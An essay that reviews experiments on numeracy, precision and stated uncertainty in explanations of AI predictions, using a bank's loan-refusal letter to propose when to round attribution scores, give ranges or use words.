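Most numeracy tests are short sets of arithmetic questions. In *The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (1997) asked women how many heads to expect in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, how many of 1,000 people would win a prize if each had a 1% chance, and what percentage equals 1 in 1,000. Only 16% answered all three correctly.

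Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001) added eight easier or more practical questions in *General Performance on a Numeracy Scale among Highly Educated Samples*. Some well-educated people couldn't identify the largest risk among 1%, 5% and 10%. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012) wrote harder questions for *Measuring Risk Literacy*, because many educated people get nearly full marks on the older scales. In one, a town has 1,000 people, and 500 of them sing in a choir. The choir has 100 men, and 300 of the other 500 people are men. The task is to find the probability that a randomly chosen man is in the choir. It is 100 out of 400, or 25%, but it is easy to divide by the wrong group and get 20% or 10%.

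The choir question is good practice for reading explanations, because 43.4% also depends on its denominator. Unlike the choir question, the statement "accounts for 43.4% of this decision" does not give the reader enough information to find the right denominator.

### What numeracy changes

*Numeracy and Decision Making* (Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2006) compared more and less numerate people in four experiments. In a test of framing, participants rated students' work after seeing an exam score as either 74% correct or 26% incorrect. The wording affected the ratings, more so among less numerate participants.

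In another experiment, participants judged the risk of discharging a psychiatric patient. Some read that 10% of similar patients commit a violent act, and others read that 10 out of every 100 do. Less numerate participants judged the risk higher when they read "10 out of every 100", while the wording made little difference to the more numerate. Participants also chose which of two bowls of jelly beans to draw from, hoping for a colored bean. One bowl had 9 colored beans in 100 and the other had 1 in 10. About a third of the less numerate chose the bowl of 100, which had more colored beans but a lower chance of drawing one, compared with about one in twenty of the more numerate.

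The last experiment shows that high numeracy can mislead people too. Some participants rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and nothing to lose. Others rated a bet with the same chance of winning $9 but a 29 in 36 chance of losing 5 cents. The second bet is slightly worse, but more numerate participants rated it as more attractive than the first. Less numerate participants did not show this effect. Peters and colleagues suggest that comparing $9 with a 5-cent loss makes the $9 feel like a lot.

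Less numerate readers are swayed more by the wording and format around a number, while more numerate readers get more meaning from its exact value, including meaning it doesn't have. If this carries over to explanations, changing "raised your risk" to "lowered your chance of approval" should affect less numerate applicants more, and an unjustified comparison between 43.4% and 28.7% should affect more numerate ones more. Nobody in these experiments read an explanation of a model's output, so both predictions are untested.

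Being good at arithmetic also doesn't help if a percentage has no clear meaning. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, asked people in five cities what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on about 3 in 10 days with a forecast like that. New York was the only city where most people chose this answer. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common interpretation was that it will rain for 30% of the day. The forecast does not specify what the 30% is a percentage of, so people supplied their own answer. An applicant who reads "your risk of default is 23.7%" might think she will miss 23.7% of her payments.

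Numerate readers may also be more suspicious. High scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, who tend to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, usually do well on numeracy tests too, because the puzzles involve arithmetic. A very exact number could therefore give numerate readers more to reason with but also make them doubt its source. Without a direct test, a bank can't assume that numerate readers are less likely to be misled by false precision.

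### Reading a narrative instead of a chart

The next question is what happens when people read explanations of real models. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 turn tables of SHAP values into short narratives. In a survey of 68 people, participants played a bank employee and answered the same types of question with a narrative and with a SHAP chart:

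| Question | Correct with narrative | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarizes why the person got this rating? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (same decision as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The narratives clearly helped people summarize the model's reasons, and probably helped them predict the effect of a change. The gap on the third question could be chance. The last question has no correct answer, so the table gives the share of people who made the same decision as the model. That share was identical, so better understanding of the model's reasons did not make people follow the model more or less often, at least in a sample of this size.

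Between 72% and 85% of people also preferred the narratives to charts for ease, confidence, speed and willingness to use them. But answers based on narratives took 10.6% longer on average, so people who said that narratives helped them understand faster judged their own speed poorly.

Readers can find a narrative convincing without checking it. In a separate survey, 66 people without a data science background found the narratives convincing 93.2% of the time. One sample narrative in the paper describes a refused loan applicant as living in "their own house", although the table beside it lists the applicant as renting. It also describes savings of less than 100 German marks as "significant". A reader with only the narrative could notice the odd description of the savings, but not the mistake about the house.

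The sample narratives do not quote SHAP values, so the survey does not show what would happen if they included figures such as 43.4%.

### Feeling able to act on an explanation

For the loan applicant, the most useful test is whether an explanation helps her get a loan next time. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. The first of four equal groups got no explanation. The second saw a points system that showed exactly how the algorithm reached its decision. The third saw the importance of each feature, computed with the Shapley method. The fourth saw counterfactuals, which give the loan amount and the duration at which the algorithm would have approved the loan.

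Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they had the means to change their application and get the loan. They then answered two questions about how to change it, and two about which features had counted for or against them.

| Explanation | Feels able to change the outcome (1 to 7) | Correct answers on what to change (out of 2) | Correct answers on what counted for or against (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
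| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Shapley | 4.46 | 0.55 | 1.52 |
| Counterfactual | 4.86 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

The Shapley explanation best showed people what had counted for or against them. It also made them feel more able to change the outcome, but their answers about what to change were hardly better than those of people given no explanation.

The questions help to explain this. One asked how to change the loan amount, and the right answer was to ask for €3,500, more than twice the original sum. A Shapley value describes how much the current amount contributed to the current prediction, but not which way the prediction would move if the amount changed. People therefore had to guess, and most would guess that a smaller loan is easier to get.

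The loan applicant has the same problem with "your debt ratio accounts for 43.4% of this decision". She may feel that she now knows what to work on, but the number doesn't show how far the ratio has to fall, and adding more digits would not change that. The experiment was limited because the refusal was imaginary and everyone judged the same application, but the gap between feeling able to act and knowing what to do was large.

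### Text beside a chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added text to charts instead of replacing the charts with text. They showed 128 people seven charts about AI systems, including a credit risk model and a heart attack model. Each person saw every chart once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After each chart, people rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

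With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both rose in all seven scenarios, though one of the seven increases in trust could be chance. The increases were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check, and in an earlier sample of 63 people who read texts by GPT-4o. Nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically linked to the increase in perceived understanding. The researchers note that people might trust the model more because they actually understood it better, or because a fluent text made them feel that they did. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

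The prompt also told GPT-5.6 Sol to include relevant accuracy improvements in the texts and to support the idea of people and AI working together. The text about a system that inspects circuit boards reported that its heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives readers a reason to trust the system more, whether or not the text makes the chart clearer, so favorable numbers like these could account for some of the rise in trust.

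People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most in both understanding and trust. Truss and colleagues asked about education and experience with AI but did not measure numeracy. They found an effect on trust but did not test whether people understood the charts correctly or acted on the predictions.

### Narratives that do not improve decisions

Lukassen and colleagues did test decisions, but with language models in place of people. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 act as readers and make 2,730 judgments about 60 weekly forecasts from their household electricity system. The researchers compared each reader's accuracy with and without the narrative, while the SHAP values were available in both cases:

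| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

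None of the first four differences is statistically significant, but the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that narratives could still have a modest benefit. For the fourth task, for example, the data fit anything from somewhat lower odds of a correct answer to odds more than four times as high.

The second experiment included a placebo, a narrative that the system had written about a different week. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The paper concludes that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. The evidence for this is limited, because the rise with the wrong narrative was just short of significance (p = 0.051) and narratives did not raise confidence in the last three experiments. Still, accuracy with the wrong narrative was 45.8%, and readers showed little sign of noticing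 that it described another week.

The clearest result comes from the last task, in which readers judged whether each forecast was reliable. The researchers replaced past consumption figures with values that did not fit the season, such as very low figures in winter, and reran the forecast and the SHAP calculation. The system then wrote a narrative that accurately described the new SHAP values. Readers recognized only 30% of the corrupted cases without a narrative and 15% with one. On normal data, their accuracy rose from 95.0% to 98.3% with narratives, so the narratives mostly made them more inclined to call any forecast reliable. Averaged over both kinds of data, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 56.7%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

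Suppose a bank clerk enters an applicant's monthly income in the field for annual income. The model predicts a high risk, and SHAP correctly attributes most of it to income. The written explanation then reads, "Your income is far below that of most applicants, which raised your estimated risk by 14.2 percentage points." The number matches the SHAP value, but the sentence makes an obvious data-entry error look like a finding.

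Results from language models may not apply to people. The two models could read the SHAP values as easily as the narrative, so the narrative mostly repeated what they already had. The people in the survey by Martens and colleagues struggled with SHAP charts, so narratives could help them more. The researchers expect that people would be misled more easily than the models were, because fluent writing sways people more, but this has not been tested.

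### Confidence percentages that match the AI's accuracy

Researchers have studied stated confidence with human readers more thoroughly, and several of those studies measured how much readers relied on the AI. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age and occupation. After making their own prediction, they could switch to the AI's or, in some groups, hand over the decision without seeing what the AI had predicted. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, which was well calibrated and given as a rounded frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10".

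People who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when the confidence was above 80%. Below that level, seeing it made little difference. People who did not see it switched about equally often in easy and hard cases. The paper calls this trust, but it is reliance, because the researchers counted what people did without asking how they felt.

Although people's reliance on the AI was better directed, their final predictions were no more accurate. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so a low confidence figure did not identify cases where their own judgment was better. A confidence figure can improve decisions only if the reader knows something that the AI does not.

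A follow-up with nine people replaced the confidence figures with a bar chart of SHAP values. Their reliance on the AI looked the same as when no extra information was shown. Nine people are too few to rule out an effect, but the study found no sign that readers could judge the AI's confidence from the size of the bars.

The frequencies were in steps of one in ten, and even figures that coarse changed when people relied on the AI.

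### Confidence percentages that are wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when the percentages are miscalibrated. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. Only its average stated confidence differed between the three groups of 42:

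| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Rating of trust in the AI's predictions | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 4.99 | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 5.17 | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 5.22 | 7.2 points |

People in the first group adopted much less of the AI's advice than those in the last group but rated their trust in it almost the same, and the differences in trust were not significant. A bank that asked its loan officers only whether they trust the model would have missed the effect on their reliance.

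People make less accurate decisions when the percentage shown for an AI's confidence is too high or too low. Suppose someone is 75% sure that a photo shows Paris, and the AI suggests Rome. If the AI's real chance of being right is 70%, she should keep her answer. A label of 80% gives her a good reason to switch, and she will be wrong more often. A label of 60% gives someone who is 65% sure a good reason to keep her answer when she should switch.

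Participants had practiced with the AI before the main task, but only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one recognized that it was miscalibrated.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and showed them after every practice task whether it had been right. About three quarters now recognized the miscalibration, but they also trusted the AI less. Participants rated their trust in the overconfident AI's predictions at 4.42, compared with 5.22 in the first experiment. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their final accuracy did not improve. The AI's predictions were as good as before, but people seemed to take its misstated confidence as a sign that the predictions themselves were bad.

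In this experiment, the warning moved people from following the AI too much to following it too little. A bank with a doubtful percentage would therefore do better to correct it than to print it with a warning.

Professional experience does not remove the effect. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images with the help of an AI that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores made the clinicians trust the AI's suggestions more, but also rely on them too much, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them trust and agree with the AI less and take longer to decide. The sample is small, and everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected some of the results.

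Here the trust ratings did change with the percentage. The clinicians rated their trust in each suggestion separately, whereas Li and colleagues asked about the AI in general. A percentage may well raise someone's trust in one diagnosis without changing their opinion of the system that made it.

### What is known about the digits alone

None of these experiments compared two explanations that differed only in their decimals, such as "accounts for 43.4% of this decision" and "accounts for 43% of this decision". Ehsan and colleagues compared numbers with many decimals to words, Lukassen and colleagues compared a narrative with no narrative, and Li and colleagues changed the value of the percentage. The kidney cancer experiment in the previous section varied only the decimals, but the number was a personal risk, not a share of a decision.

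In the study by Li and colleagues, raising the average stated confidence from 60% to 80% raised adoption by 29 points, or about 1.5 points for each point of confidence. If the same rate held for tiny changes, going from 70% to 70.4% would raise adoption by about 0.6 points. That is negligible next to the differences between participants, whose adoption rates had a standard deviation of around 20 points. Any noticeable effect of adding a decimal would therefore have to come from how it looks rather than from the change in value.

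Readers' reliance can change while their trust stays the same, so equal trust ratings would not show that the decimal is harmless. An experiment has to record what readers decide.

The two percentages in the loan example probably affect readers differently. A loan officer who reads that the risk is 23.7% may have her own estimate to compare it with, so the finding that people adjust less from precise starting points could apply. Hardly anyone has their own estimate of how much the debt ratio "accounts for", so the 43.4% is more likely to have the effect that Ehsan and colleagues found, in which people see a number they can't interpret and take it as a sign that the system is capable.

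Extra digits can also change a decision by breaking a tie, even if they don't impress the reader. Suppose another applicant reads that her debt ratio accounts for 35.1% of the decision and her missed payments for 34.8%. If she can afford to fix only one this year, she will probably choose the debt ratio. Rounded to whole percentages, both are 35%, and she would have to choose on other grounds, such as which is cheaper to fix. If rerunning the SHAP calculation could easily reverse the order, a choice based on the decimals is effectively random.

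## Choosing the digits, the range or the words

The debt ratio's score of 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points, has a standard deviation of 0.9 points when the bank reruns the SHAP calculation and 2.0 points when it retrains the model. The bank can use these figures to decide how many digits to print, or whether to print a number at all.

### A rule for the digits

1. Take the standard deviation of the number that will appear in the text. If the bank prints the average of several runs, it should use the standard error instead.
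2. Double it to get an approximate 95% margin.
3. If the margin is more than half of the number, use words.
4. Otherwise, round the number to the smallest of the steps 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on that is at least as large as the standard deviation, and write "about" in front of it.

With a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the margin is 1.8 points and the 95% range is about 4 to 8 points. The margin is less than half of 6.2 and the rounding step is 1, so the bank should write "about 6 points". With a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the margin is 4 points and the range is about 2 to 10 points. The margin is more than half of 6.2, so the bank should write "one of the larger factors".

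The cutoff in step 3 is a judgment. When the margin is half the number, the top of the range is three times the bottom, so a single figure in the middle describes neither end well.

Step 4 follows from how much error rounding adds. If the score has a standard deviation *s* and the bank rounds to steps of size *w*, the typical error of the printed number is, on average,

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{w^2}{12}}$$

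For *s* = 0.9 points, this gives:

| Rounding step | Printed number | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.02 |

Dropping the decimal adds almost no error, because the random variation is already much larger than a tenth of a point. Rounding to the nearest 5 nearly doubles the error, so the rule also prevents rounding too much.

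The replacement and calibration checks used a stricter standard, a margin of no more than half a rounding step. That standard is right for a bare "6", which implies that the answer isn't 5 or 7, but "about 6" allows for both. If the bank suspects that readers skip "about", it can print the range.

The bank also needs enough runs to apply the rule. With five runs, the true standard deviation could be between 0.5 and 2.5 points, and the rule gives a number at the low end of that interval and words at the high end. With 20 runs, the interval was 0.7 to 1.3 points, and the rule gives "about 6 points" at both ends.

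The bank would have to average 81 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.1 and justify "about 6.2". The extra digit would rarely be worth the computing time, since hardly any applicant would act differently on 6.2 than on 6.

### The loan explanation before and after

If the other three scores also vary by 0.9 points between runs, the rule gives:

| Feature | Score in points | Margin as a share of the score | What to write |
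|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +6.2 | 29% | "raised the estimate by about 6 percentage points" |
| Missed payments | +4.1 | 44% | "raised the estimate by about 4 percentage points" |
| Income | −2.8 | 64% | "lowered the estimate" |
| Account age | +1.2 | 150% | Nothing |

The score for account age would have the wrong sign in about 9% of runs, so even "raised the estimate" would be doubtful.

The original explanation was:

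> Your debt ratio accounts for 43.4% of this decision; your risk of default is 23.7%.

The bank can replace it with:

> Our model estimated your risk of default at about 24%, compared with 15% for the average applicant. Your debt ratio raised the estimate by about 6 percentage points, more than any other factor.

The new version doesn't state a share of the decision, so readers don't have to guess the denominator. It also presents the 24% as the model's prediction, because the bank can't check the model's predictions for people it refuses. The claim "more than any other factor" holds in about 95% of reruns if the errors in the scores are independent.

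If the bank also wants to give advice about a future application, the variation between retrained models matters, and the wording has to be weaker:

> If you apply again with the same debt ratio, it will probably be one of the larger factors in our estimate.

If all four scores vary independently across retrained models, each with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, missed payments would outrank the debt ratio in 23% of those models, so calling the debt ratio "the largest factor" is too strong. But the debt ratio would be among the two largest factors in about 92% of them, which supports "one of the larger factors".

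### Accuracy and informativeness

The rule applies Budescu and Wallsten's principle that a statement should be as precise as the uncertainty allows. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) traces this principle to Aristotle's remark that an educated person seeks only as much exactness as the subject allows.

An estimate can also be too imprecise. "Your debt ratio changed the estimate by somewhere between 0 and 50 points" is almost certainly true but too vague to help the applicant. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, by Yaniv and Foster, describes a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, in which coarse estimates are more likely to be right but less useful. The paper examines this trade-off in three studies in which people ranked estimates in order of preference.

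Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued that researchers should judge an estimate partly by what its recipient needs. They thought this could help explain puzzling results on confidence intervals, such as people giving ranges so narrow that they contain the true value less often than claimed. Someone who wants to be useful may give a narrow range even though a wider one would be more likely to contain the true value.

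Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory choose how coarse an answer to give by balancing informativeness against the risk of being wrong. But Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that when people know too little to give an answer that is both informative and safe, they often give one that is more precise than their own confidence supports. They can avoid this conflict when "don't know" is an option.

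A template that must always print a percentage has no such option. The bank should therefore let the software leave a number out.

### What rounding loses

The strongest evidence against coarse estimates comes from forecasts of world events. Friedman and colleagues begin with the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". He took that to mean the odds were good.

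Defenders of vague wording argue that world politics is too complex for precise probabilities. Friedman and colleagues quote an intelligence analysis textbook's question about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Vague wording could even improve accuracy by moderating overconfident forecasts.

The researchers tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers gave numerical probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They replaced these numbers with coarser categories that matched common ways of writing about uncertainty:

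- **Two categories:** phrases like "we assess", which only imply that something is probably true.
- **Three categories:** low, moderate and high confidence.
- **Seven categories:** the official scale of probability words for US intelligence analysts.

Friedman and colleagues found that the coarser versions were consistently less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme forecasts, short time horizons or one particular scoring rule. A broad range of forecasters could use the finer scale well. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse categories discard the judgments of the most accurate forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events.

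The Brier score shows how large such losses can be, because rounding raises its expected value by the square of the rounding error. If calibrated probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the forecaster rounds them to steps of size *w*, the average added cost is

$$\frac{w^2}{12}$$

Without rounding, the average score would be 0.167, so the costs are:

| Form | Average added cost | Increase in the score |
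|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 point | 0.000008 | 0.005% |
| Nearest 10 points | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| Seven equal categories | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| Nearest 25 points | 0.005 | 3.1% |
| Three equal categories | 0.009 | 5.6% |
| Two equal categories | 0.021 | 12.5% |

A lender's predictions are not spread evenly from 0 to 1, so rounding them to the nearest 10 points loses more of the model's value than it would if they were. Suppose they are spread evenly from 0% to 30%, which matches the average of 15%. Telling every applicant 15% would add 0.0075 to the Brier score, so that is the most the model can gain by telling applicants apart. Rounding to the nearest 25 points adds 0.0045, which loses 60% of that gain. Rounding to the nearest 10 points loses 11%, and rounding to the nearest whole point loses only 0.1%. For loan risks, the lender should round to about 1 or 2 points, if its calibration data support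 that.

The problem with coarse rounding is clearest for rare outcomes. Risks of 0.5% and 4% both become 0% when rounded to the nearest 10 percentage points, although the second is eight times the first.

Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, raises a different objection to rounding, which is that readers can't always tell whether a round number is an approximation. Someone who guesses that there is a 12% chance of the UN declaring a famine in South Sudan may round it to 10% to avoid seeming overconfident. Lewis recommends keeping the 12% and separately describing its resilience, meaning how much the estimate is likely to change with more information or thought.

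Rounding can also cause errors when someone uses the numbers in further calculations. If the bank rounds all four contributions to whole points, 15 + 6 + 4 − 3 + 1 gives 23%, not the 24% in the letter. A loan officer who checks the sum will think something is wrong.

Lewis's advice suits readers who will calculate with the number, such as auditors and risk analysts. It suits applicants less well, because extra decimals make a risk harder to remember and slightly less believable. The bank can keep 0.062 and its standard deviation in the file and print "about 6 points" in the applicant's letter.

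The forecasting result does not support the decimal in 6.2. The forecasters' digits held up when tested against real outcomes, but rerunning the SHAP calculation would usually change the .2.

### The available forms

A bank can express the debt ratio's contribution in at least five ways:

| Form | Wording | What has to be stable |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded number | "raised the estimate by about 6 percentage points" | The size, to within half of the number |
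| Range | "raised the estimate by 4 to 8 percentage points" | The standard deviation itself, which takes around 20 runs |
| Rank | "raised the estimate more than any other factor" | The order of the top two factors |
| Verbal category | "was one of the larger factors" | Membership in the top group |
| No number | "raised the estimate" | The sign |

The sign is the safest claim. Even with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the debt ratio's score would be negative in only about 0.1% of retrained models.

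A rank doesn't show the size of the gap between factors. The debt ratio would be "the largest factor" whether missed payments added 6.1 points or 0.1. If the gap matters to the applicant, a rounded number for each factor is better.

### How readers respond to ranges

Organizations often worry that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. A third of them saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another third also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". These are the average ratings:

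| Text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| With a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| With a verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as more uncertain but hardly reduced their trust in it (a drop of 0.21, which was not statistically significant). The verbal warning lowered trust by 1.01. The warning did not include the likely size of the error, so readers could imagine a very large one.

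In a second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, and people rated the number as about equally uncertain. So if the bank prints "2 to 10 points" instead of "4 to 8 points", readers may not become more careful, probably because they don't know what a normal range is. This is a reason to switch to words when a range becomes very wide.

A larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), supports the main result. It surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found that giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly at most, and had no effect on trust in its source.

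Averages can hide disagreement between readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while more-educated women generally wanted to see it. A bank writing to the general public could therefore print the rounded number and offer the range on request.

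### Ranges in an AI tool that people used for a week

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, tested ranges with people who had money at stake. They gave 51 American drivers who carry passengers or deliver food through apps seven days' access to a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. One group saw average estimates for the week and for each hour, and a second saw a total for each day instead of the week. A third saw averages with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. The last group saw the same ranges with hedged wording about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average.

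The researchers measured trust on a scale from 1 to 5 before the drivers began using the tool. They also recorded whether drivers kept up or increased their use from one day to the next. The last column gives the estimated chance that drivers did so after a day when they earned less than expected and less than the tool had estimated.

| Display | Initial trust | Chance of continued use |
|---|---|---|
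| Weekly average | 3.34 | 32% |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 50% |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.37 | 59% |

Ranges raised initial trust, although the researchers had predicted they would lower it. Daily averages and hedged ranges made drivers more likely to keep using the tool but did not raise their trust. By the end of the week, trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

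The groups had only about 13 people each, and the measure counted drivers who skipped the next day's survey as having stopped relying on the tool. The "finer" estimates covered shorter periods but did not have more digits, so they provide little evidence about the choice between 6.2 and 6.

Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges paid particular attention to the optimistic end. One lost trust in the tool because its pessimistic figures seemed too low to be true. A loan applicant who reads that paying off debt could lower her risk by "2 to 10 points" may likewise plan on 10.

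### Words and credibility

Probability words have the opposite problem, since they often convey a recommendation more clearly than a probability. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, in which a financial advisor predicted whether a stock would rise substantially. Some people read that a rise was "unlikely" and others that it had about a 20% chance (25% in the second experiment). Other groups read "likely" or a figure of 70% or 75%. Participants then learned what had happened and rated the advisor.

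When advisors gave a low probability and the stock rose anyway, the one who used a number seemed more credible than the one who said "unlikely". When the stock fell, the reverse was true. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Collins and Mandel explain this by the direction the words imply. "Unlikely" sounds more clearly like advice not to buy than "a 20% chance" does, so people give the advisor more credit when the stock falls and more blame when it rises.

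So neither format is always more credible. The researchers recommend giving forecasts as numbers and any advice separately, with reasons. The loan example shows why, since "unlikely to default" is a true description of an applicant with a 24% risk but sounds like a reason to approve the loan.

Words are also imprecise. In the second experiment, participants translated "unlikely" as 48% on average and "likely" as 63%. The standard deviation for "unlikely" was 27 points, so readers disagreed widely about its meaning. Published reviews had suggested that "unlikely" means about 20%. The researchers suspect that context matters, because their participants read the word in a story rather than on its own.

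Readers could differ just as much over what "one of the larger factors" means. The bank can at least use the phrase consistently by defining it in writing, for example as "among the top two factors in at least 90% of retrained models". It can then tell the applicant directly, "Your debt ratio and your missed payments were the two largest factors."

### Showing or suppressing uncertain scores

A chart of attribution scores can show the uncertainty of each bar. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compared this with shrinking the uncertain bars. Participants decided whether to accept a wine, using a system that predicted its quality from measurements such as alcohol and acidity. Some measurements were unreliable, which made the attribution scores based on them unreliable too.

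One version of the chart displayed the uncertainty of each score. Another reduced the scores of uncertain features and shifted some of the weight to other features. For example, when the alcohol reading could be off by a percentage point, its score fell from +2.5 to +1.3. Users could still see the original scores by hovering over the chart.

The main experiment had 131 participants, who judged 15 wines with each of two displays:

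| | Ordinary chart | Uncertainty shown | Uncertain scores reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per wine | 15.3 seconds | 18.3 seconds | No significant difference from the ordinary chart |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Trust (1 = slightly agree, 2 = agree) | 1.35 | No significant difference from the ordinary chart | 1.92 |

Showing the uncertainty took people about 20% longer and did not improve their decisions. Reducing the uncertain scores increased both trust and correct decisions.

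The second result needs caution because the researchers chose wines on which the system was right, so anything that made people follow the system more closely would have raised their accuracy. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the system is wrong, which is when a reader most needs a warning.

People can also use uncertainty to support what they already believe. In interviews for the same study, one participant thought a low level of vinegar taint should have raised a wine's score. The system gave the taint level −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0, so she added a point to her own estimate. An applicant who is sure her income helped her could read a range of −1 to +3 points in the same way.

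For a bank, reducing a score would also change what the number means, since 0.062 would no longer be the SHAP value. Leaving out a doubtful factor is simpler but can still mislead if the factor is large. The rule should therefore keep the factor in the text and remove only its number when the margin is large relative to that number.

### Uncertainty for the whole answer, each step or each word

A language model's explanation contains many claims, and the software can attach a figure to each of them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how finely to do this. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Participants could click on links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of these displays:

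- **Output level:** one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer.
- **Relation level:** a diagram with a percentage for the main claim and for each argument for or against it.
- **Token level:** red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

| | None | Output | Relation | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8% | No significant change |
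| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7% | No significant change |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Word-by-word highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, and the diagram made them check its answers less. None of the displays improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people with the diagram felt able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

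The displays differed in design and in how they calculated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. The uncertainty figures also came from a model that can be overconfident when it is wrong. Still, a letter with "±1.8" beside every factor could discourage an applicant from asking the bank to check its data. One sentence inviting her to correct errors, such as a wrong income, would probably be more useful.

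### Making a language model state only what it can support

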